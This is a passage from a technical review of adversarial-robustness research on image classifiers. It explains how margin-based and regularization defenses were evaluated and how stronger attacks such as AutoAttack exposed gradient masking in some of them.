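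None of the four component attacks was reliable alone. For each network, Croce and Hein measured how much higher robust accuracy was under each attack than under the best attack. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for APGD with targeted DLR.

Croce and Hein changed the attacks for randomized defenses, whose outputs vary from run to run. They averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and left out FAB, because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test of any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore lists the lowest known robust accuracy next to the accuracy under AutoAttack.

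### A defense that pushes level sets away from the data

Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, proposed a margin defense that shows how much the choice of loss can matter. A level set of a function is the set of inputs where the function has a given value. If F is the logit margin for a picture's true class, the level set F = 0 is the decision boundary of that class, and the defense moves this boundary away from the training pictures.

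In each round of training, Atzmon and colleagues first look for a point p on the boundary for each picture. They can do this with repeated steps like DeepFool's, but for their robust networks they used a line search, which narrows down where F changes sign.

The trainer also needs to know how p will move when the network's weights change. The search gives the position of p but no formula that connects it to the weights. Atzmon and colleagues supply one. If θ₀ are the current weights and θ the new ones, then to first order

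p(θ) = p − F(p; θ) ∇F(p; θ₀) / ‖∇F(p; θ₀)‖₂².

Suppose training raises b by 1 in the linear classifier from earlier, whose score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b. The score at a boundary point rises from 0 to 1, so by the formula the point moves 1/5 = 0.2 away from the positive class. The example with a score of 10 now scores 11, and its l2 margin grows by the same 0.2, from 2 to 2.2. In a deep network the formula is exact only for very small changes, which is enough for gradient descent.

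Leaving out a constant weight, the loss for each training picture is

max(0, t − s·d),

where d is the distance from the picture to p, t is a target distance, and s is 1 if the network classifies the picture correctly and −1 if it doesn't. With t = 0.045, a correctly classified picture at distance 0.03 contributes 0.015, and one at distance 0.05 contributes nothing. A misclassified picture at distance 0.01 contributes 0.055, and the trainer can lower this by moving the boundary toward the picture. Atzmon and colleagues measure d along a single pixel coordinate, the one in which F changes fastest at p.

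This is much more direct than enlarging the logit margin, but it doesn't guarantee a large input margin. The point p may not be the nearest point on the boundary, so the loss can be zero even when another part of the boundary is closer than t.

The loss also puts no limit on the size of the logits, because it depends only on where the boundary lies. Suppose the logit margin F rises by 4,000 for each unit of l-infinity distance from the boundary. A picture 0.03 from the boundary then has a logit margin of 120. A cross-entropy attack gets a gradient of zero there, although an adversarial example exists within ε = 0.031.

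Something like this happened in one of their networks. Atzmon and colleagues tested it with 20 steps of PGD and compared it with two standard methods on the same architecture, a ResNet-18. One was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. The other was TRADES, a variant that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed pictures. They first used the cross-entropy loss. While revising the paper, they discovered that their networks were weak against PGD on the logit margin, and they added that attack to the evaluation. The CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031 were:

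| Training method | ε or target distance in training | Unperturbed pictures | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on the logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.031 | 81.0% | 47.29% | 46.58% |
| Adversarial training | 0.045 | 74.97% | 49.84% | 48.02% |
| TRADES | 0.031 | 83.04% | 53.31% | 51.36% |
| TRADES | 0.045 | 79.52% | 53.49% | 51.22% |
| Level sets | 0.045 | 81.3% | 79.74% | 43.17% |

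The new method beat TRADES by 26 points when the attack maximized cross-entropy, but came last when the attack targeted the logit margin. Switching attacks lowered the standard methods' robust accuracy by at most about two points, so an evaluator who knew only those methods would have had little reason to distrust the cross-entropy attack.

Atzmon and colleagues attribute the weakness to large gradients at the level set, meaning that the logits change very steeply there. The architecture also mattered, since the same method showed no sign of masking on a smaller convolutional network, where its robust accuracy was 38.45% against attacks on cross-entropy and 38.54% against attacks on the logit margin. They suspect that their ResNet-18 ranked lower because of its batch-normalization layers, for which they hadn't adapted the method.

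Croce and Hein later attacked the ResNet-18 network with AutoAttack at the same ε. The network classified 81.30% of unperturbed pictures correctly. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 79.67%, so the attack succeeded on fewer than two pictures in a hundred. Accuracy fell to 41.16% under targeted DLR, 40.73% under FAB and 47.99% under Square Attack. Under all four attacks combined, it was 40.22%.

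The published figure of 43.17% was therefore about 3 points too high, an error no worse than that for TRADES, whose published figure of 56.43% fell to 53.08%. Atzmon and colleagues' figure was nearly right because they went beyond the usual cross-entropy attack and published the less favorable result. If they had relied on cross-entropy alone, they would have claimed almost twice the robust accuracy that AutoAttack found.

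The gap between their published robust accuracy and AutoAttack's result was larger on MNIST. They reported 97.35% at ε = 0.3, also using PGD on the logit margin, and AutoAttack reduced this to 90.85%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 90.86% on its own, so it accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Rescaling experiments confirm that the size of the logits caused most of the attack's failure on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran PGD with cross-entropy on each version. Almost every component of the gradient was zero before the logits were divided, and dividing them made the attack far more effective.

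Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. When they attacked the same network with 100 steps of PGD on plain cross-entropy, its robust accuracy was 79.12%. They also ran the attack with the logits divided at every step by the gap between the two largest, which makes this gap exactly 1. With two classes, the factor p₂ would then be about 0.27 for any correctly classified picture, however large the original logits were. This attack reduced robust accuracy to 40.15%, within a point of AutoAttack's result. Their own refinement, which computes the best scale at every step, reduced it to 40.12%.

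The same comparison shows that a scale-free loss isn't always the best. Untargeted DLR left this network with 45.10% robust accuracy, while the plain logit margin left it with 40.07%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that rescaling also lowered the robust accuracy of a defense that weights its training examples.

### When an attack without gradients does better

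An attacker who can compute gradients can also run attacks that don't use them, so the best attack with access to gradients must be at least as strong as the best attack without them. If Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, finds an adversarial example for an image on which APGD failed, then one exists and APGD missed it.

If two attacks on the same network leave different robust accuracies, the difference is the minimum share of pictures on which the weaker attack missed an adversarial example. On Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, a gradient attack, and 47.99% under Square Attack. APGD therefore missed adversarial examples on at least 31.68% of the test pictures. Masking is an obvious possible cause, but the difference doesn't prove it, since a bad step size or too few steps could have the same effect.

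Athalye and colleagues list this among several warning signs. Others include a single-step attack beating an iterative one, random sampling finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack doesn't, and a much larger ε failing to raise the success rate.

The sign was visible in Atzmon and colleagues' own MNIST results. They attacked their network directly and also with adversarial examples made for other networks, which requires no gradients from the network under attack. Accuracy was 99.23% under direct PGD on cross-entropy and 97.78% on examples made for an adversarially trained network, although those examples should have been less effective than the direct attack. When they attacked the logit margin instead, the direct attack was more effective, as expected, with accuracy of 97.35% compared with 97.87% on the examples made for the other network.

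Croce and Hein's results make it possible to check how well the sign works. They tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, and for nine of these the published robust accuracy was more than 10 points above AutoAttack's. Square Attack beat APGD with cross-entropy on five of the nine, and on none of the other 16. So the sign gave no false alarms in this group, but it missed four of the nine badly overestimated networks. The table compares four CIFAR-10 networks at limits of about 0.031, including one that used bilateral adversarial training, a faster variant of adversarial training:

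| Network | APGD with cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sets | 79.67% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |

In the first two columns, the gradient attack does slightly better than Square Attack against both TRADES and bilateral adversarial training, as it should. But AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 2 more points for TRADES, compared with 30 more for bilateral adversarial training.

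Square Attack is usually weaker than the gradient attack, APGD. Even on the TRADES network, which has useful gradients, Square Attack left accuracy 4 points higher than APGD did. A network can therefore weaken APGD considerably before APGD does worse than Square Attack. We can't tell from which accuracy is lower how far either is from the true robust accuracy.

*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows how this test can mislead a defender. The paper reported that attacks with full access to the network were more effective than attacks without it, and that iterative attacks were more effective than single-step ones. It concluded that the defense did not mask its gradients, and reported a robust accuracy of 32.32% on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein re-tested the network, the attacks were still in the expected order, but the network had almost no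 robustness. Its accuracy was 33.91% under Square Attack, 8.16% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 0.28% under AutoAttack.

A network can show this sign without being fragile. Square Attack beat APGD with cross-entropy on all nine MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's main evaluation. One of those networks was certified to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.32% under APGD and 93.97% under Square Attack, so the gradient attack missed some adversarial examples even though the network was provably robust on most images.

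*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) plots how the loss changes as a picture moves along an attack direction. On a defended network without masking, the loss rises gently because the boundary is farther away. On a network with masked gradients, it rises sharply near the picture and then quickly falls, so the slope at the picture is a poor guide to the loss a little farther along that direction.

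Attacks that don't use the network's gradients can also be too weak to expose masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that Square Attack and a form of PGD that estimates gradients from the outputs can both be weak against randomized ensembles whose individual networks mask their gradients. These ensembles combine several networks at random. An evaluator who tried only these two attacks and ordinary PGD could see all three fail on an ensemble that isn't robust.

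## Why did training on a linear estimate of the margin fail to give robustness?

The linear margin estimate takes one forward pass and one gradient calculation, so a training loss can include the input margin with little computation. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, trained networks to increase this estimate and reported higher accuracy under attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with a slightly simplified form of this loss and several modified versions of it. None of these networks had more than 0.13% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

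### How wrong the estimate can be

Let g(x) be the gap between the true class's logit and one rival's. Close to x, the gap is roughly linear:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

The attacker wants the shortest δ that brings the right-hand side to zero. As with a linear classifier, the length of this δ is g(x)/n, where n is the dual norm of ∇g(x). The linear margin estimate is this length for the rival class with the highest logit. Another rival can give a smaller length if its gap has a steeper gradient, so Elsayed and colleagues computed the length for all nine rivals on CIFAR-10.

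The error comes from replacing g with a straight line. Suppose that along one direction the logit margin is

g(t) = 1 − 0.1t − t².

At t = 0 the logit margin is 1 and its slope is −0.1, so the estimate is 1/0.1 = 10. But g reaches zero when t² + 0.1t = 1, at about t = 0.95. The estimate is more than ten times too large because the logit margin falls slowly at first and then faster and faster.

The linear estimate can also be too small. If g(t) = 1 − t + 0.2t², the estimate is 1, but g falls more slowly as t grows and reaches zero only at about t = 1.38. With 0.3t² instead, the estimate is still 1, but g never reaches zero.

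The same rule holds in any number of dimensions, provided g curves the same way everywhere. If g curves downward in every direction, it lies below its linear approximation. It is therefore already zero or negative where the approximation reaches zero, so the true distance is at most the estimate. If g curves upward in every direction, it lies above the approximation, which is positive at every shorter distance, so the true distance is at least the estimate. In real networks, g curves both ways, and an attacker can choose the best direction for the attack. In the earlier DeepFool example, the score was linear along the gradient, and the estimate was too large only because the score curved downward along x₂.

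Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how much curvature matters when a quadratic function describes the loss well. Their algebra carries over to the logit margin. Let ν be the strongest downward curvature of g in any direction, meaning how fast the slope steepens per unit of distance. Then the l2 margin is at least

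(n/ν) · (√(1 + 2νg/n²) − 1).

In the first example, g = 1, n = 0.1 and ν = 2, and the formula gives 0.95. This value is exact because a single dimension has only one direction. Their upper bound implies that however small the gradient is, the margin can't exceed √(2g/ν), which is 1 in this example.

The estimate has no such limit. If training flattens the slope at t = 0 from −0.1 to −0.01 and changes nothing else, the estimate rises from 10 to 100, while the true distance rises only from 0.951 to 0.995. A network can therefore produce a huge linear margin estimate by becoming flat right around each training image, even though the boundary barely moves.

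Curvature is easy to overlook in a ReLU network because the network bends only at the edges between linear pieces, and the second derivatives of the logits at an image are zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measure curvature by comparing gradients at two points some distance apart.

### The loss and its frozen denominator

Elsayed and colleagues' loss for one picture and one rival class is

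max(0, γ − g(x)/n),

where γ is a target distance. In the linear example with a score of 10 and a gradient norm of 5, the estimate is 2, so a target of 3 gives a loss of 1. If a picture of the same class had a score of −5, the network would misclassify it, its signed estimate would be −1 and its loss 4. The trainer either adds up the losses for all rivals or takes the largest, and adds some ordinary cross-entropy loss. The method allows any norm. It can also apply the same formula at hidden layers, with the layer's activations in place of the picture.

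Elsayed and colleagues mention that Matyasko and Chau had derived a similar approximation in 2017, with promising results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The denominator n is computed from a gradient, so differentiating it with respect to the weights requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this by treating n as a constant in each weight update and recomputing it on the next forward pass. Training with this shortcut took only 20% to 60% longer than training with cross-entropy. On MNIST, they found little difference in accuracy with and without the shortcut.

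The shortcut does, however, change what the loss rewards. When the weights change a little, the estimate changes by approximately

(change in g)/n − (g/n²) · (change in n).

Treating n as constant drops the second term. Suppose the trainer multiplies the linear classifier's weights and its constant b by 1.1. The score rises from 10 to 11 and the gradient norm from 5 to 5.5, so the margin is still 2. In the formula, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.2. Without the second term, the update appears to increase the margin from 2 to 2.2. On the next pass the trainer computes n = 5.5 and gets a margin of 2 again, but the loss still favors larger weights, and the same thing happens at every step.

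The loss would stop increasing the estimate once it reached γ, but scaling the logits never raises the estimate to γ. Elsayed and colleagues also set γ very high on CIFAR-10, at 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000, while the average estimated distance for test images at the input layer was about 100. Most images probably never came near the target. The margin term doesn't limit the size of the logits, though weight decay or another part of the training may.

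Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) make a closely related objection in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*. They argue that if no gradient flows through the denominator, the method only enlarges a normalized logit, which is a less effective way to lengthen the perturbation an attacker needs. Their method runs DeepFool on each training image for up to six steps and differentiates through the whole calculation, including the gradients inside it. On MNIST, the test error on unperturbed images was 1.79% with ordinary training, 1.46% with the denominators held constant and 0.90% with the full gradient. This contradicts the small difference that Elsayed and colleagues found, but the two methods differ in other ways too, and neither comparison measured robustness.

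Restoring the missing term doesn't make a one-step estimate reliable. With the full gradient, training can raise g/n by shrinking n, which may barely move the boundary, as the example with slopes of −0.1 and −0.01 shows. Yan and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this problem because DeepFool continues past the flat region until the label changes.

Yan and colleagues reported that the average distance measured by DeepFool on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.10 to 0.22 for a 20-layer residual network and from 0.16 to 0.32 for a 56-layer one. But DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the margin, and the networks were trained against it, so the true margins may have grown less, or not at all. The measurements are better evidence that the margins were small than that they grew. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even 0.32 is well below 0.5, the usual l2 limit on CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues mainly wanted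 better accuracy on ordinary pictures, which they got on all the data sets they tried, though each training epoch took 6 to 14 times as long.

### What the original attacks could show

Elsayed and colleagues tested their networks with FGSM and with an iterative version of it, which takes several small steps but lacks PGD's random start. They attacked each network directly, and they also tried adversarial examples made for a network with ordinary cross-entropy training. At a perturbation limit of 0.1 they reported these results:

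- On MNIST, with examples made for the ordinary network, accuracy was 67% for cross-entropy training and 90% for the best margin network.
- On CIFAR-10, also with examples made for an ordinary network, a margin network was about 14 percentage points more accurate than one with cross-entropy training.
- On ImageNet, under direct FGSM, accuracy was 33% for cross-entropy training and 44% for the margin network.

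On MNIST, one of the margin networks even did better under direct attack than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

In the ImageNet test, the ordinary network had no defense but still classified a third of the pictures correctly, which suggests that the FGSM attack was weak. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, at a limit of 4/255, had an accuracy of 38.0% under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. Since FGSM can miss adversarial examples on more than a third of the pictures, an 11-point lead under FGSM is weak evidence that one network is more robust than another.

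The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures in the list come from an even weaker test, because the attacker made the perturbations without using the margin network. The iterative attack is a better test, but it can still fail if the network's gradients are useless. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider other ways of generating perturbations.

They also tracked the average estimated distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10. For test images, it was about 100 with the margin loss and 70 with cross-entropy. Both figures were linear estimates, which the margin loss was designed to increase, rather than distances found by an attack. The estimate could therefore rise by 43% without any increase in the actual margin.

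### The 2025 re-test

Brooks and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a margin defense matter. They compared Elsayed and colleagues' loss with DyART, a 2023 method by Xu and colleagues that finds points on the boundary and computes how they move when the weights change. DyART shares the basic idea of the older loss but adds several refinements, and Brooks and colleagues added some of these to the older loss to see what each contributed:

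- A burn-in period, in which the network trains on cross-entropy alone for several epochs before the margin term comes in.
- An exponential loss, which penalizes small margins much more than larger ones and ignores misclassified pictures.
- Distances found by FAB in place of the linear estimate.
- A soft boundary, which blends all the rival logits into one smooth quantity so that the trainer needn't treat each rival separately.

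All the networks were VGG-16s, an older and fairly small architecture, and perturbations were limited to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. From each search over training settings, Brooks and colleagues kept one network for its accuracy on unperturbed pictures and one for its accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy. Except for the ordinary network in the first row, the table shows the networks kept for their accuracy under APGD.

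| Training method | Unperturbed pictures | APGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear estimate | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Linear estimate, burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| Linear estimate, burn-in, exponential loss (weight 25) | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| Linear estimate, burn-in, exponential loss (weight 1,000) | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
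| FAB distance | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| FAB distance, soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The weight is the importance of the margin term relative to cross-entropy. At a weight of 1,000, training on the linear estimate seems to work very well only when the network is tested with the cross-entropy attack alone. Its accuracy under that attack was 49.26%, higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under PGD. AutoAttack's other three attacks found adversarial examples for nearly all the pictures that the cross-entropy attack had missed. DyART's accuracy was almost 16 points lower under the cross-entropy attack, but it fell only another 0.28 points under the full AutoAttack.

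The inaccuracy of the linear estimate can't fully explain the failure. FAB usually gets much closer to the true margin than a single linear step does, but the network trained with FAB distances still had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Under the weaker attack, it did worse than the network trained on the linear estimate.

Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeded because it calculates the margin's gradient more accurately. This gradient, taken with respect to the network's weights, shows how to change the weights to move the boundary away from the picture. An accurate distance doesn't provide that information. In the scaling example, the estimate of 2 was exactly right, but the update was still useless because it was based on a wrong calculation of how that number would change with larger weights.

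This would explain why the boundary stayed close to the pictures, but not why APGD with cross-entropy failed to find it. The most likely reason for that failure is that the logits grew until the cross-entropy gradient became useless, as happened in Atzmon and colleagues' network. The frozen denominator rewards larger logits, and the table fits this explanation. When Brooks and colleagues raised the weight of the margin term from 25 to 1,000, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose by more than 22 points, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.13 points.

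But this is an inference, because Brooks and colleagues give neither the size of the logits nor the separate results of AutoAttack's other three attacks, and a loss surface with sharp bends can also defeat APGD. Attacking the same networks with rescaled logits, as Yu and colleagues did with Atzmon and colleagues' network, could settle the matter. If accuracy fell to almost zero, the size of the logits would be the cause.

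### Which conclusions rest on the weaker attack

Brooks and colleagues conclude that a burn-in period increases robustness and that penalizing small margins more is very beneficial. Both conclusions rest on accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy. Burn-in raised that accuracy from 14.29% to 27.64%, and the exponential loss with the larger weight raised it to 49.26%. Under AutoAttack, the corresponding accuracies are 0%, 0% and 0.13%. These additions may have made the networks better at resisting one attack without making them more robust.

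How the networks were chosen could have added to the problem. If some settings in a search mask the gradients more than others, picking the network with the highest accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy favors the settings that mask most. Searching with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, such as DLR, would be less likely to favor them.

The results of both attacks are consistent with their third conclusion, that a more accurate estimate of the margin doesn't necessarily improve robustness. The finding is limited, though, because the networks all score zero under AutoAttack at 8/255, which therefore can't show whether some are more robust than others. A minimum-norm attack on the same networks would show whether any version of the loss had moved the decision boundary a little.

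The fourth conclusion, that an accurate gradient of the margin greatly improves robustness, does rest on AutoAttack results, but the comparison behind it changes several things at once. DyART combines the gradient with burn-in, the exponential loss, a weight of 1,000, FAB distances and the soft boundary. No network in the study had all the other components without the gradient, so the study doesn't isolate the gradient's effect.

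DyART's gradient didn't guarantee robustness either. With other training settings, the method produced a network as fragile as the rest. This network, which Brooks and colleagues kept for its 84.89% accuracy on unperturbed pictures, had 18.77% robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.01% under AutoAttack, so the cross-entropy attack overstated its robustness.

Unlike the original method, the re-test by Brooks and colleagues used only the highest-scoring rival class and applied the loss only at the input. Elsayed and colleagues got their best results by applying it at hidden layers as well. A version with hidden layers might do better, but the original evaluation doesn't rule out that it only made the attacks worse at finding adversarial examples. The re-test also didn't include a VGG-16 with ordinary adversarial training, so we can't tell whether DyART's 33.24% is a gain over that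 method. Brooks and colleagues also left out weight averaging over the course of training and 10 million synthetic pictures, both of which Xu and colleagues had used to improve their results.

### Penalizing curvature

Another way to deal with a bad linear approximation is to train the network to make it more accurate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got this idea from adversarial training. They further trained ordinary networks on adversarial examples and found that the loss around test images became much less curved. As a result, simple attacks worked almost as well as complex ones. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the retrained network's accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20 steps of PGD, a gap of 4 points, compared with 38 for the ordinary network.

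To find out whether low curvature was a cause of the robustness or only a by-product, they penalized curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. Their method, curvature regularization, adds this penalty to the loss ℓ:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here z is the vector of signs of the loss gradient, scaled to unit length, and h is the distance between the two points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose this direction because the loss tends to curve most along its gradient. The penalty is zero if the loss is linear between the two points.

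The earlier example shows how this penalty differs from a linear margin estimate. For g(t) = 1 − 0.1t − t², the slope is −0.1 at t = 0 and −1.1 at t = 0.5, so the penalty, which is the squared difference, is 1. Shrinking the slope at zero to −0.01 multiplies the linear estimate by ten, but the slope at 0.5 becomes −1.01 and the penalty is still 1.

If the logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes at both points, a penalty on the loss gradient vanishes too, whatever the network does farther away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues knew that small gradients can give a false impression of robustness, and they checked for masking with more steps of PGD and with SPSA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Neither check gave a clear sign of masking. Robust accuracy at 8/255 for their larger network, a wide ResNet, was 41.4% under 20 steps of PGD, 41.1% under 100 steps,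 and 44.5% under SPSA.

Croce and Hein later tested the networks with AutoAttack and confirmed most of the claimed robustness. They measured 38.50% accuracy for the larger network, 2.9 points below the published figure, and 33.70% for a smaller one, compared with a published 36.3%. Both networks are less robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which kept 44.04% accuracy under the same attack. Curvature regularization takes less computation, since it needs only 20 epochs of further training on an existing network, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented it as a way to understand adversarial training rather than to outperform it.

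### Penalizing the error of the linear approximation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, go further and search for the place where the linear approximation is worst. They define

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|,

where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within ε. (This γ is unrelated to Elsayed and colleagues' target distance.) It measures how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere in the allowed region. The change in the loss is the change that the gradient predicts plus the error of that prediction, so for every δ within ε

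|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

Their method, local linearity regularization, adds both terms on the right to the training loss, each with its own weight. It evaluates the gradient term at the perturbation where the approximation is worst.

With this penalty, a network can't gain by being flat only near the picture. If an adversarial example exists within ε, the network gives the true class a probability of at most one half there, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the loss at the original picture is 0.05, it rises by at least 0.64 between the two points, and the gradient term and γ together must account for that rise. A network that is perfectly flat at the picture but has a boundary nearby would therefore have a large γ.

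The trainer can't compute γ exactly, so it searches for it with a few gradient steps. If that search fails, the penalty will be too small. Adversarial training has the same problem when its attack is too weak. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps per picture produced CIFAR-10 networks whose loss was extremely nonlinear near the training pictures, with γ around 10, and whose robust accuracy under a strong attack was 0.0%. With four steps, γ fell to about 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to 45.91%. Local linearity regularization reached 44.50% with only two steps.

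Qin and colleagues then compared four methods on the same architecture, a 40-layer wide residual network with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. Both attacks in the table lower a difference between logits rather than raising cross-entropy, and the multi-targeted one aims at every class in turn.

| Training method | Unperturbed pictures | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
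| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| Curvature regularization | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Local linearity regularization | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training scores slightly higher than local linearity regularization under the untargeted attack. The multi-targeted attack reverses the order, because adversarial training loses more than 5 points and local linearity regularization loses about 2. Qin and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to a more nearly linear loss surface, where a weak attack already finds most of what a strong one would. If the loss were exactly linear, an attack would need only one step.

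Curvature regularization does better in Qin and colleagues' tests than in Croce and Hein's. Qin and colleagues credit their learning-rate schedule for much of the improvement in the methods they retrained. When they attacked a published network trained with curvature regularization, its robust accuracy was 37.57%.

Croce and Hein measured 52.84% for the local linearity network, compared with the published 52.81%. It was the only network in their main evaluation whose published figure AutoAttack didn't lower.

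This success doesn't prove that the linear estimate would have worked if Elsayed and colleagues had combined it with a linearity penalty. Local linearity regularization limits how much the loss can rise within a fixed ε, rather than enlarging a distance. It also searches the allowed region at every training step, so it has more in common with adversarial training than with a margin estimate taken at a single point. Both regularizers differ from Elsayed and colleagues' loss because they use information from at least one other point near the picture.

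The benefit also depended on the size of the perturbation. On ImageNet at 4/255, local linearity regularization kept 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and trained about five times faster. These figures come from an untargeted attack on 1,000 images, since targeting all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have taken days. At 16/255, local linearity regularization had 6.1% robust accuracy and 51.2% accuracy on unperturbed images, compared with 6.3% and 64.1% for adversarial training.

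## Does separating classes in feature space enlarge the input margin?

Some margin defenses work on the features that enter the network's last layer, not on the input gradient. They try to enlarge the input margin by pulling the features of each class together and pushing different classes apart. This may not work, because the input margin also depends on how far a small change in the image moves the features, which pushing the classes apart doesn't control.

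### From feature distance to pixel distance

Suppose a network assigns each picture to the class whose center lies nearest to the picture's features φ(x), and two centers are a distance m apart. If the features sit exactly at their own center, the attacker has to move them at least m/2 to reach the surface halfway to the other center. Suppose also that the feature map φ stretches distances by at most a factor L:

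‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

A perturbation of length r then moves the features by at most Lr, so it can't reach the other class unless r is at least m/(2L), the guaranteed input margin. If the features start a distance s from their center, the guarantee shrinks to (m/2 − s)/L. Multiplying all features and centers by 10 makes both m and L ten times larger, so the input margin stays the same.

Fixing the centers in advance rules out this rescaling, but the map can still stretch the input unevenly. Suppose a network with a single input maps a training example of class A at 0 to feature 0 and one of class B at 1 to feature 10, and these features are exactly the class centers. If the feature rises evenly from 0 to 10, L is 10 and the guaranteed margin is 10/20 = 0.5. If it stays at 0 until x = 0.02, climbs to 10 by x = 0.04 and stays there, L is 500 and the guaranteed margin is only 0.01. The boundary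 is then at 0.03, so the class A example has an actual margin of 0.03 instead of 0.5. A loss computed only from the features of the two training examples has the same value for both networks.

Choosing a very large m doesn't guarantee a large input margin either. If two pictures are a distance D apart and their features are m apart, L must be at least m/D, so m/(2L) is at most D/2 however large m is.

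The guarantee is only a lower bound, and the true margin is larger wherever the map stretches less than its maximum. Unlike certified methods, the two defenses below don't put a provable limit on L, so only attacks can indicate whether their margins grew.

### Learned prototypes

*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the prototype conformity loss, which gives each class a trainable center, or prototype. For a picture with features f and true class y, one of k classes, the loss is

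‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ≠y ( ‖f − wⱼ‖ + ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ ),

where wⱼ is the prototype of class j. The first term pulls the features toward their own prototype. The terms in the sum push them away from the other prototypes and push the prototypes away from each other.

Every term in the loss is a distance, so the loss has no minimum. With ten classes, if each feature vector is exactly at its own class's prototype and all other prototypes are 10 units away, the loss is −20. Multiplying all features and prototypes by 10 lowers the loss to −200 without moving the decision boundary.

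The paper states that if perturbations within ε move an image's features by at most λ, a gap of more than 2λ between the closest samples of different classes is enough for robustness. Since λ is at most Lε, this is the m/(2L) argument in another form. But the loss contains no term that keeps λ small.

The paper's CIFAR-10 experiment used a 110-layer residual network, trained with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then for another 300 with the new loss added at three depths. Under PGD at ε = 0.03, robust accuracy was 0.01% without the loss, 13.56% with the loss at only the last of these depths, and 27.23% with it at all three. Training on PGD examples as well raised robust accuracy to 46.7%.

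These attacks took ten steps of size ε/10, so a pixel can move at most ε in total, although the allowed range is 2ε wide. An attack that starts at the original picture moves a pixel to the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. The paper also tried an adaptive attack on the joint training loss, which only lowered the 46.7% to 44.75%.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed how much such settings can matter. They re-tested a different defense, an ensemble of networks, whose evaluation had also used ten steps of ε/10. Tripling the step size cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%.

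### Fixed centers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, which replaces cross-entropy altogether:

½ ‖z − μ_y‖²,

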